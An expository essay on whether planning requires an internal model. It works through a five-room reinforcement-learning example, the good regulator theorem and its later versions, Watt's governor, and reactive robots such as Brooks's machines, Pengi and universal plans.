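# Does planning require an internal model of future and absent states, and which systems plan?

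## What planning, models and absent states mean

Planning, in the ordinary sense, is choosing an action by considering what would follow from it. A traveller who checks a timetable before leaving home compares journeys that have not happened, most of which never will. On the usual account, something in the traveller must represent those journeys, and psychologists and engineers call it an internal model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting.

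Some people doubt that planning requires an internal model. Many devices and animals get where they need to go with no obvious model inside, and neural networks designed without one now solve puzzles that seem to require it. Whether the doubters are right depends largely on what counts as planning, what counts as a model, and how strictly we read "requires". An example set in a small building is enough to clarify these terms.

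### Five rooms

A building has rooms A to E, with food in D. Doors join A to B, B to D, A to C, C to E and E to D. A machine in A has to pick a door. It can reach the food in two moves through B, or in three moves through C and E.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from reward. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as far as it matters for what happens next. While the doors and the food stay put, the current room is enough. An *action* is a move through a door, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over time. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, however the system arrives at it. The *transition function*, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ for a given state $s$ and action $a$. In this building it is dull: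 moving from B towards D leads to D with probability 1. (If that door jammed one time in ten, the same move would lead to D with probability 0.9 and leave the machine in B with probability 0.1.)

An *absent state* is any state other than the current one. For a machine in state A, states C and D are both absent. If the machine always goes by way of B, C is also *counterfactual*, meaning the machine would be in C only if it did something it may never do.

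The simplest machine follows fixed rules that send it from A to B and from B to D. It is a *reactive system*, meaning that its action depends on current input and fixed rules.

A second machine holds a *cached value* for each move, a stored score learned from past outcomes that contains nothing about where the move leads. The term goes back to the neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), who used "caching" for one of two ways in which brains might control action. The scores come from walking around. Say that reaching the food pays 1, and that reward loses a tenth of its worth with each move of delay (a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9). After each move, which brings some reward $r$, the machine adjusts one score:

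$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the score. With $\alpha = 1$ and every score starting at zero, the first walk through B changes only the score of the last move, B to D, which becomes 1. After the second walk, the score of A to B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The route through C is longer, so the score of its first move, A to C, changes only on the third walk, when it becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. From then on, the machine compares 0.9 with 0.81 and goes to B.

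The third machine uses *look-ahead*, which means it works out the consequences of possible actions before acting. It has a list of the five doors and a note of where the food is. The list is a *world model*, meaning anything that lets one read off the transition function or a usable part of it. From A, the machine runs through the list, finds food two moves away via B (worth 0.9) and three moves away via C (worth 0.81), and goes to B.

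All three machines make the same move, so an observer who saw only that move could not tell them apart. Researchers call learning *model-free* when a system learns a policy or cached values directly from reward, and *model-based* when it learns or uses a world model and chooses actions with it. The fixed-rule machine has learned nothing, so strictly speaking it is neither.

### A shut door and a moved meal

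Now someone shuts the door between B and D and enters that fact once into each machine, with no further practice. The fixed rule cannot use the fact, so that machine goes to B. The look-ahead machine deletes one line from its list and counts again. The only route from B to the food now goes back through A and takes five moves, so B is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the machine goes to C.

Even if the message overwrites the one cached value it concerns, so that the score for B to D drops from 1 to 0, the score for A to B is still 0.9, because that number carries no record that it depended on the door. So the machine walks into B, where the best remaining score is 0.81 for going back to A. The score for A to B starts to fall only after that move. One wasted trip is enough with $\alpha = 1$, since the score drops to 0.73, but it takes seven trips with $\alpha = 0.1$.

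In the next test, the door is open again, the old scores are restored and the food is moved to E. The transition function is the same as at the start; only the goal has changed. The look-ahead machine changes one entry, which swaps its results for B and C. C is now worth 0.9 and B 0.81, so it goes to C. The other two machines go to B. Daw and colleagues describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves", so a machine that relies on them has to collect new outcomes before its scores reflect the food's new location.

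Look-ahead has this advantage only when the machine's model includes the change. If a builder cuts a new door straight from A to D and nobody adds it to the list, the look-ahead machine keeps going through B. More computation won't help, because every calculation uses the outdated list. A machine with cached values that occasionally tries a random door might well find the shortcut first.

### Planning by mechanism or by effect

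The textbook definition in reinforcement learning identifies planning by its mechanism, as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. It doesn't specify when the computation must happen. A machine could work through the list of doors overnight, store 0.9 and 0.81 beside the two exits from A, and consult only those numbers in the morning. This counts as planning under the textbook definition, but if someone shut a door before the machine set out, it would rely on outdated scores, just as a machine that had learned its scores by walking would.

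Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, object that such definitions emphasise the mechanism (explicit look-ahead) over the effect (foresight). Their test case is a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, which raises the question of whether a definition should exclude it just because of how it works internally. They prefer "a behaviourist approach", which judges an agent by its behaviour, such as how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

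This view has some merit, but a big enough table can copy the behaviour over any fixed range of situations. Five rooms, four other places for the food and 32 ways of setting five doors make 640 situations. A machine with 640 stored answers would switch to C at once in both tests above, without comparing anything. Guez and colleagues guard against this by choosing puzzles with far too many layouts to memorise, but that does not settle whether the network has formed its own model, which is what matters for deciding whether planning needs one.

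### Describing and choosing

"World model" is an even looser term than "planning". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" because researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* discusses an influential classification by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which counts planners as one kind of world model, alongside renderers (which draw a scene) and simulators (which predict the next state).

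It is better to define a world model separately from the planner. The model describes what would follow from an action, and the planner chooses which action to take. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction, treating the planner and the policy as separate components that query the model. Its example is a weather emulator, which can be a good world model with no planner attached. The list of doors likewise contains no preference for D over E and can't act on its own. The fixed rule picks an action without describing what would follow from it.

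*Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "model" for a representation of the world's state at one time, of its dynamics, or of both. The note that the food is in D would count as a model, but nobody could work out a future state from it without the list of doors. A model can also be accurate for one step but unreliable over several. If it is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Chu and colleagues therefore require more of a simulator than good one-step predictions. Among other things, its forecasts must change sensibly when the action changes. If a forecast were the same whichever door the machine took, it would be useless for choosing between doors, however accurate it was.

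### Explicit, implicit and as-if models

The list of doors is an *explicit model*, a separate component that other parts of the system use. But Zhu notes that one can also see a policy as containing an implicit model, and the five rooms show how it could.

Suppose all the doors are open and a machine stores the best first move from each of the five rooms towards food in each of the other four, which makes twenty answers. The machine contains no list of doors, but every answer is a move to a neighbouring room, and together the answers use every door, so an observer could redraw the map from them. This is an *implicit model*, which one can recover from a system's internal activity or its behaviour even though nobody built it in as a component. A machine that only seeks food in D has just four answers (A to B, B to D, C to E, E to D), and none of them uses the door between A and C. The more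 goals a system can serve, the more of the map its choices reveal, and a recent theorem on general agents makes this precise.

An *as-if model* is a weaker kind of model, one that an observer can consistently attribute to a system whether or not any part of the system stands for anything. Someone who watches the machine follow its fixed rule could say that it acts as if it believed there was food beyond B. But its behaviour is also consistent with a map on which C and E do not exist. The model comes from the observer, because nothing in the machine supports one map over the other.

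A system does not necessarily use a model that can be recovered from it. For example, an outsider could extract a map from the machine with twenty answers, but no part of the machine uses that map.

### Three senses of "requires"

The textbook definition of planning includes the use of a model. Under that definition, no experiment can test whether planning requires a model, and the open question is which systems plan.

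A requirement *by mathematical necessity* would mean that any system that succeeds well enough, over a wide enough range of goals, must contain the information in the transition function, whatever its designers intended. The twenty answers are a simple example. Such a result would be informative even to someone who defines planning by its effects, but it would show only that the system contains this information. The system might still not look ahead.

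In the third, everyday sense, a model is necessary *in practice* because the alternatives take too much memory or learning. A table of 640 answers is manageable, but for a ring of thirty rooms with thirty doors, the same kind of table would need more than 900 billion entries, while a list of the doors would need only thirty lines. Guez and colleagues mention a similar motive for using models in learning, which is that the rules of chess are often easier to learn than the value of every chess position. But Daw and colleagues point out that searching a deep tree of possible futures takes memory and time and is prone to error, whereas reading off a cached value takes almost no work. So a model can be necessary in practice for a large building that keeps changing but not for a small one that never changes.

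### Four questions

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) breaks planning into forming plans, evaluating their consequences and being guided by them. Add a test of what happens under change, and the result is four questions that apply to a thermostat as well as to a language model:

1. Does anything inside the system stand for absent states?
2. Does the system compare options by their predicted results?
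3. Does the comparison settle the action?
4. Does the choice change at once, without new trial and error, when the goal or the world changes?

For the machines in the five rooms the answers are as follows.

| Machine | Absent states? | Compares results? | Comparison settles action? | Changes at once? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | No | No | Nothing to compare | No |
| Cached values | No, only scores | Compares scores, not results | Yes, by score | No |
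| Look-ahead with a list of doors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 640 stored answers | Not as a separate part; the doors are recoverable | No | Nothing to compare | Yes |

The 640 stored answers show why the fourth question is not enough by itself, although it is usually the easiest to test. The third question is needed to rule out a different kind of system that only appears to plan. A machine could work out both routes, display the results on a screen and then follow its fixed rule anyway. The answers also depend on when the questions are asked. For the machine that computes its scores overnight, the answer to the first two questions is yes during the computation, but by morning the answers are the same as for any other machine with cached values.

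## Thermostats and engine governors

Thermostats and steam-engine governors each hold one quantity steady while their surroundings disturb it, which engineers call *regulation*. Neither seems to plan, but a theorem from 1970 has led many people to say that even a thermostat must contain a model. If they are right, models are very common, and finding one in a system is only weak evidence that it plans.

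### How the two devices work

A simple thermostat has a temperature sensor, a dial and a switch. With the dial at 21 °C, the switch turns the heater on when the sensor reads 20 or less and off when it reads 22 or more. In between, the switch stays where it was, so that the heater doesn't turn on and off rapidly. The room's temperature therefore cycles between 20 and 22.

The thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed, so if someone opens a window on a freezing night, it does nothing until the air around its sensor has cooled. Turning the dial to 23 changes its behaviour at once, without any learning, so it handles a new goal better than the machine with cached values did. But it does this by comparing a reading with a number, not by comparing possible actions. It also can't adjust to a change in what the switch does. If an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner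 by mistake, the thermostat will go on cooling a cold room indefinitely, because nothing inside it describes what switching on leads to.

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. Suppose workers disconnect one of the machines that the engine drives:

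1. The load drops, so the flywheel and the spindle speed up.
2. The balls swing outwards and the arms rise.
3. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, the flywheel slows, and the arms sink again until the forces balance.

If $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $\omega$ the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing between engine and spindle, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ gravity and $r$ a friction constant, the arms obey

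$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

The spin throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction damps the swing. At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle $\theta$ where $\cos\theta = g/(l\,(n\omega)^2)$. Half-metre arms settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 44 degrees when it makes 50. The equation contains only present quantities, not the engine's future speed, and the mechanism never computes what a different valve setting would do.

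### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made Watt's governor famous outside engineering with *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one that repeatedly measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates the change in steam pressure needed and then the valve adjustment, and adjusts the valve. The computational governor manipulates internal representations in discrete steps. Watt's does the same job without those steps and, van Gelder argued, without representations. He proposed that minds might be more like Watt's governor.

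The natural objection is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave four reasons to reject this, and William Bechtel replied to each in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder first argues that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks it doesn't matter whether they use the word. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve could use, and anyone explaining the device to a puzzled listener would start there. Van Gelder also says that a mere correlation between the arms' angle and the speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but in his view a state does represent something when another part of the system uses it for the information it carries, as the valve linkage uses the angle of the arms.

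Van Gelder then denies that the angle and speed are even correlated, since the angle lags whenever the speed is changing. But Bechtel points out that a late or wrong representation is still a representation. Van Gelder's deepest objection is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considers too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a thing can stand in for something else and also help to change it.

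Bechtel's replies seem right on his modest definition of representation, though someone who wants the word to mean more can still side with van Gelder. The dispute makes little difference for planning, because the arm angle stands at most for the engine's current speed, or its speed a moment ago. No part of the governor stands for the speed the engine *would* reach if the valve opened further. Bechtel calls the arm angle a very low-level representation. He mentions other philosophers' argument that long-range planning requires a higher kind, because it concerns things that are not present, but he leaves that argument open and suspects that many tasks thought to need such representations may not.

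### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). They believed it made model-building compulsory for engineers rather than optional, and showed that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

Their setting consists of disturbances $D$, events $S$ in the system that the disturbances affect, the regulator's responses $R$, and outcomes $Z$. In their example, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle of approach belong to $D$, the motion of bird and gun to $S$, the variables in the hunter's brain to $R$, and hits and misses to $Z$. The proof leaves out $D$. It assumes that the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and it describes a regulator by the probability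 $p(r \mid s)$ of each response in each state.

A regulator succeeds, on their criterion, when it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero when the outcome is always the same, even if that outcome is bad. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C), which would do very well by this measure.

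In this small example, the system's state is the weather, each kind of weather is equally likely, and the shutters insulate perfectly. The entries give the resulting room temperature.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool | Close the shutters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold | 20 °C | 12 °C | 4 °C | 20 °C |
| Mild | 28 °C | 20 °C | 12 °C | 20 °C |
| Hot | 36 °C | 28 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

If a regulator always does nothing, the temperature is 12, 20 and 28 degrees equally often, which gives an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If it heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather, the temperature is always 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

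The proof first shows that all the responses an optimal regulator ever gives in a particular state lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat or do nothing, and otherwise acts as just described. It gets 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and 12 degrees with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If it heats on 60% of cold days instead of half, the entropy drops to 0.57, and if it always heats, to zero. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy. If a regulator's responses in the same state lead to different outcomes, its entropy can be lowered this way, so it isn't optimal.

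A regulator could still choose at random between responses that give the same outcome. On a cold day, heating and closing the shutters both give 20 degrees, so alternating randomly between them doesn't increase the entropy of the outcome. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex and set it aside. The remaining regulators give exactly one response in each state, so the response is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$.

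In the table, two responses give 20 degrees in each kind of weather, so eight functions from weather to response are optimal. One of them is to close the shutters whatever the weather. A regulator that does this needs no thermometer and meets every condition of the theorem, yet nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it. *A Straightforward Explanation* mentions such constant functions and sensibly concludes that the regulator isn't a model of anything.

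Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of a system if its responses are a function of the system's state. The function may map different states to the same response, so even a regulator that always responds the same way counts as a model. After listing many possible definitions of a model, they remark that one could apparently make almost any assertion true "simply by adjusting the definitions", including their own title. They believed that their definition picked out a case worth stating, but it is much weaker than what most readers take the title to mean.

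The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state, which the usual examples lack. A reader commenting on *A Straightforward Explanation* objected that an ordinary room thermostat measures the outcome (the room's temperature) and not the disturbance. Conant and Ashby distinguish *error-controlled* regulation, which reacts once the outcome has drifted, from *cause-controlled* regulation, which reacts to the disturbance, and say that only the cause-controlled kind can bring the entropy to zero. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. A centre in its brain generates heat after its blood has cooled, but normally its skin detects cold air and the body responds before the blood cools.

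A cow produces heat when cold air reaches its skin, before its blood cools. Nothing in the cow has to represent the cooling that would otherwise follow, because the cold air is already present and a fixed connection from skin to muscle would be enough to trigger the response.

The 1970 paper's title is still more influential than its theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model and says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) repeats the general claim. A thermostat's sensor carries information about the room that the switch uses, so on Bechtel's definition it represents the present temperature. But we can learn this by looking at the sensor, and the theorem adds nothing. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats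 the 1970 paper as an inspiration but says the theorem has little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

### Remembering before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) set out to prove something closer to the original theorem's title. He points out that the original result would count a regulator as a model even if it merely copied the system's state to its output. Giving the regulator indirect evidence about the state fixes this, but the proof still shows only that a good regulator is *equivalent* to one that first works out the state and then responds. A stored table of responses could also be equivalent to such a regulator.

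Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator first receives evidence $X$ about the system and keeps only part of it, $M$. It then receives $Y$, which determines its task, and must choose an action using only $M$ and $Y$. Wentworth assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility and stores as little information in $M as it can while doing so. The tasks must also vary enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence justify different beliefs about the system, at least one possible task requires different actions.

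Suppose food is in either room D or room E, and a machine gets one clue before learning its task. Some clues leave a 60% chance that the food is in D, and others leave a 70% chance. If the only task is to go to the likelier room, the machine can store "D" in both cases and forget the percentages. Now add a task in which entering D loses 0.65 points and finding food there earns 1 point. Entering is worthwhile at 70% but not at 60%, so the machine's memory $M$ must distinguish the two cases. Two different clues that both leave a 60% chance call for the same action in every task, so storing which one appeared would waste space. With enough tasks, $M$ must therefore distinguish clues exactly when they justify different probabilities. Up to a choice of code, $M$ is the probability distribution $P(S \mid X)$ over the system's states $S$ given the evidence $X$.

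This is a model inside the regulator, and the argument explains that it is there because the regulator has to prepare for tasks that haven't yet been specified. (The proof about agents that can pursue many goals also depends on a variety of tasks.) In the five-room example, though, this model corresponds to the note saying where the food probably is, not the list of doors. If $S$ were tomorrow's weather, $M$ would be a forecast, which does stand for an absent state. But the regulator's response doesn't affect $S$ in this set-up, so the forecast leaves out what each response would lead to. That knowledge is in the rule that turns $M$ and $Y$ into a response, and the rule could be a table.

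The conditions are also demanding. A thermostat has one task and remembers at most whether its heater is on, so the result does not apply to it. The proof covers only regulators that act optimally and store no more information than they need, and a trained neural network may do neither. One reader of Wentworth's post took it to show that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, which may be true but does not follow from the proof.

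### A controller that copies the disturbance

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control theory, the *internal model principle*, in 1976. A defect in Watt's governor illustrates the problem it addresses. Each valve opening corresponds to one arm angle, and each steady arm angle to one speed, so an engine that needs more steam to carry a heavier load settles at a lower speed. If the valve opens by five percentage points for every turn per minute lost, a load that needs ten extra points makes the engine run two turns per minute slow for as long as the load lasts.

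The remedy is an integrator, a component that keeps adjusting the valve opening until the error is zero and then holds it there. With no error, its output is constant, like the extra load it cancels. If the load rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs a component that oscillates at the same frequency. The principle is roughly that if a feedback controller completely cancels a whole class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the machinery differs slightly from its design, it must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

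An oscillator of this kind comes closer to a model of the future than anything else in these devices. It embodies the rule by which the load changes from one moment to the next, which is part of the transition function. However, it runs in step with the load rather than ahead of it, and it produces a single output without comparing alternatives. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that, under the principle's assumptions, one can interpret a controller as performing Bayesian filtering, which means updating an estimate of a hidden state with each new reading, but this estimate also concerns the present rather than the future.

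### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings, by changing what it means to have a model.

In this definition of a good regulator, an agent and its environment form one system that moves in discrete, deterministic steps. An observer picks a *good set*, the combined states that count as success. For a thermostat, this could be every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. A *regulating set* is a non-empty collection of states inside the good set that the combined system never leaves once it is there. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

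If the room in the earlier thermostat example warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off, the system cycles through four states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. These form a regulating set. The observer identifies the thermostat's "beliefs" by listing the temperatures that occur with each switch position. When the switch is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, at 21 or 22.

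These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 20 or 21 and heats it for one step expects 21 or 22. If the sensor then reads 22, they can rule out 21. The thermostat switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes both 21 and 22. This loses some information, but the definition allows an agent to forget as long as it never rules out the truth.

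The theorem says that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues say, the beliefs and goals are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". They are also open about how much depends on the observer. The largest regulating set for the same thermostat gives it much vaguer beliefs: 19 to 24 degrees when on, and 20 to 25 when off. Nothing in the device makes one set of beliefs the correct one. (Descriptions of Watt's governor in the terms of active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour, attribute beliefs to it in much the same spirit.)

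Virgo and colleagues give the trivial example of a doorstop, which holds a door open merely by existing. It has one state, so it has one belief, roughly that things are in the regulating set and will stay there, which never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, has beliefs that shift with every clue. Because the theorem covers both, it can accommodate robots and simple creatures that seem to manage without a model, but having a model in this sense no longer distinguishes a detective from a doorstop. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

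The attributed model does include the future in a sense, since it has a rule for how the environment changes after each action. But this is an as-if model, and the observer copied the rule from the environment. The test for consistent beliefs checks the rule only for actions the agent takes in states it considers possible. With the four-state regulating set, the thermostat never switches off at 20 degrees, so an observer could consistently attribute to it a model in which switching off at 20 degrees starts a fire. To choose by look-ahead, a system needs some account of what would follow from actions it may never take, and none of these theorems shows that a good regulator must contain one.

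## Robots that react without a map

A thermostat may manage without look-ahead only because its job is easy. In the second half of the 1980s, several researchers built machines that did harder jobs, such as crossing an office or playing a video game, with little or no look-ahead. Critics replied that these machines either avoided tasks that call for planning or relied on planning someone else had done.

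### Classical planners

Until then, most AI researchers assumed that an intelligent machine acts by making a plan and carrying it out. A classical planner starts with a list of facts and a list of operators, which are descriptions of actions. In the five-room building, the facts would include "the machine is in A" and "the door between A and B is open". The operator for moving from A to B requires both facts, and its effect is to replace "the machine is in A" with "the machine is in B". Given the goal "the machine is in D", the program tries chains of operators, with each step producing a list of facts that describes an absent state, until one of the lists includes the goal.

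Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute finished around 1970, used a planner like this to get around a few rooms containing large painted blocks. Ordinary offices are harder because the search grows quickly with the number of facts, and people move things while the program is still searching. The robot also needs a way to get the facts. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) describes MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks's complaint that researchers had invented tidy models of the world and assumed that the senses could somehow supply them.

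### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, proposed dividing a robot's control system into activities instead of into stages such as perceiving, modelling and planning. Each activity has its own connection from sensors to motors. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

1. *Avoid* treats each sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, with nearer objects pushing harder. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push and stops if something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, it stands still until someone approaches, then moves away.
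2. *Wander* picks a random heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the pushes. The result overrides the output of the first layer.
3. *Explore* looks for a distant open space, heads for it and suppresses the wandering.

Suppose the wander layer sets a heading of east with a strength of 1. A box ahead adds a repulsion of 0.6 to the west, and a wall to the south adds one of 0.4 to the north. The total is 0.4 east and 0.4 north, so the robot veers north-east, past the box. It has no rule for going round boxes and no record of where the box was a minute ago.

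Obstacles push the robot off course, so the explore layer tracks the robot's movements and corrects its heading. To do this it has to store the rough location of the distant space, a minimal stand-in for an absent state. But it holds one destination and doesn't compare the results of going to several.

Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its parts coordinated mostly by sensing what was happening rather than by sending each other messages. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. If a person put a can straight into the hand, Herbert took it away as usual. A robot following a stored plan would have had to work out that it could skip several steps.

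Brooks described his robots as having no representations. Kirsh points out that their wires carry signals that vary with walls and edges, so if that is enough for representation, the robots have representations too. This is the same dispute as the one about Watt's governor, and both concern representing things that are present.

### Pengi and the bee it is chasing

In *Pengi* (1987), Agre and Chapman made a similar case with a program that played the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits (Spector, *Situated Activity*).

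Pengi picks things out by their relation to itself and to what it is doing, such as "the bee I am chasing" or "the block next to me", whereas a classical program would give every bee and block a name and a position. Agre called Pengi's method *deictic* representation, from the linguists' term for words like "here" and "this". A single rule about "the bee I am chasing" can apply to any bee on the screen, so adding bees doesn't require more rules.

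One of Pengi's features was, roughly, "the block that the block I just kicked will hit". The collision hasn't happened yet, but blocks slide in straight lines, so the program can find the block that will be hit by scanning across the current screen. According to Kirsh, a creature driven by perception can generally anticipate the future only if the present contains evidence of it.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) objected to calling Pengi reactive. Pengi's visual system keeps a few markers on things of interest, and the same screen can lead to different moves depending on where the markers are. The objection is fair, since a purely reactive system has no memory, but the markers only point at places on the current screen. Chapman also conceded that Pengi was specific to one game, did not improve with practice and could not recognize certain kinds of new situation.

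### Universal plans and the size of the table

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, kept the planner but ran it in advance. His program built a *universal plan* from a goal and a set of operators. The plan gives a response for every situation the robot might meet, so if someone sabotages the robot's work, the robot looks up the response to the new situation and carries on.

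The best-known objection came from Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*. Suppose a robot has three yes-or-no sensors (is the door open, is the battery low, is someone in the way) and any combination of readings can occur. The robot can then face $2^3 = 8$ situations. If it can only go or wait in each one, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible universal plans. With ten sensors, there are 1,024 situations and $2^{1024}$ plans.

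Nobody has to store such a plan row by row, so Ginsberg considered circuits that compute the answer. Each gate in his circuits has two inputs and one output, which allows 16 types of gate. In a circuit with $g$ gates and $a$ possible actions, there are $2g + a$ connections to make, and each can come from any of the $g + n$ gates and sensors. So the number of different circuits is at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

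With ten sensors and one action to switch on or off, 62 gates can produce fewer than one in twenty of the possible plans. The same formula gives these approximate minimums for larger robots:

| Yes-or-no sensors | Situations | Gates that most plans need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | at least 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | at least 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | at least 20 million |

Ginsberg puts the growth in the number of gates at around $2^n$. The formula gives slightly slower growth, but ten extra sensors still multiply the number by several hundred.

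Chapman replied that this count applies to arbitrary functions, and useful behaviour isn't arbitrary. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A rule such as "go unless something is in the way" needs very few gates, however many other sensors the robot has.

He backed this up with a program. Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote Blockhead in a day. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which can form about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Blockhead copies the rightmost stack it can see:

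1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of that stack.
2. It finds another block with the same label, marks it and checks whether anything is on top.
3. It moves any blocks on top to the table, one at a time.
4. It adds the cleared block to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one block. If the marker is now over empty space, the copy is finished.

Blockhead never distinguishes the $10^{56}$ arrangements, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way. The gate count makes Blockhead look somewhat simpler than it is, since it leaves out the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. It matters more that the task provides a visible copy of the finished stack, which is itself an absent state, and that the table has room for everything, so clearing a block never makes a later step impossible. On a crowded table, Blockhead could run out of places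 to put blocks, and the order of its moves would start to matter.

Jonsson and Bäckström turned the argument into a theorem in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They call a universal plan complete, in the weakest sense, if it always reaches the goal when the goal is reachable. If the "polynomial hierarchy" of problem classes does not collapse, as most complexity theorists believe, then for some problems no complete universal plan can be both small and fast, with size and running time that grow only polynomially with the problem. A plan can easily be fast if it is an enormous table arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions. It can easily be small if it is a program that works out a whole solution at every step and outputs only the first move, but such a program is a planner and may take a very long time.

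Their proof uses problems in which each move permanently sets one variable to true or false. The goal is to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three settings. A setting may look harmless when the program makes it, even though it has made the goal unreachable. Neither Pengi's markers nor Schoppers's compact notation can avoid this difficulty in every case. But they proved only that some problems are this hard, and a robot might never meet one.

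### Who did the planning?

A universal plan works like the 640 stored answers in the five-room building. A robot using a universal plan can change course immediately when someone shuts a door, but only because Schoppers's planner worked out the consequences beforehand.

Schoppers openly described the table as a store of reactions that uses more space to save time (*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, 1989). In a rejoinder, Ginsberg accepted that a plan covering only some situations can usefully store the results of earlier planning, but he objected to plans meant to cover every situation (*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, 1989).

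So the planner and the table together plan, as the machine in the five rooms did when it computed its scores overnight, but the table alone doesn't, because nothing in it compares results when the robot acts. A table can also be made without any planning. Trial and error could fill a small one, and natural selection presumably gave insects many of their responses.

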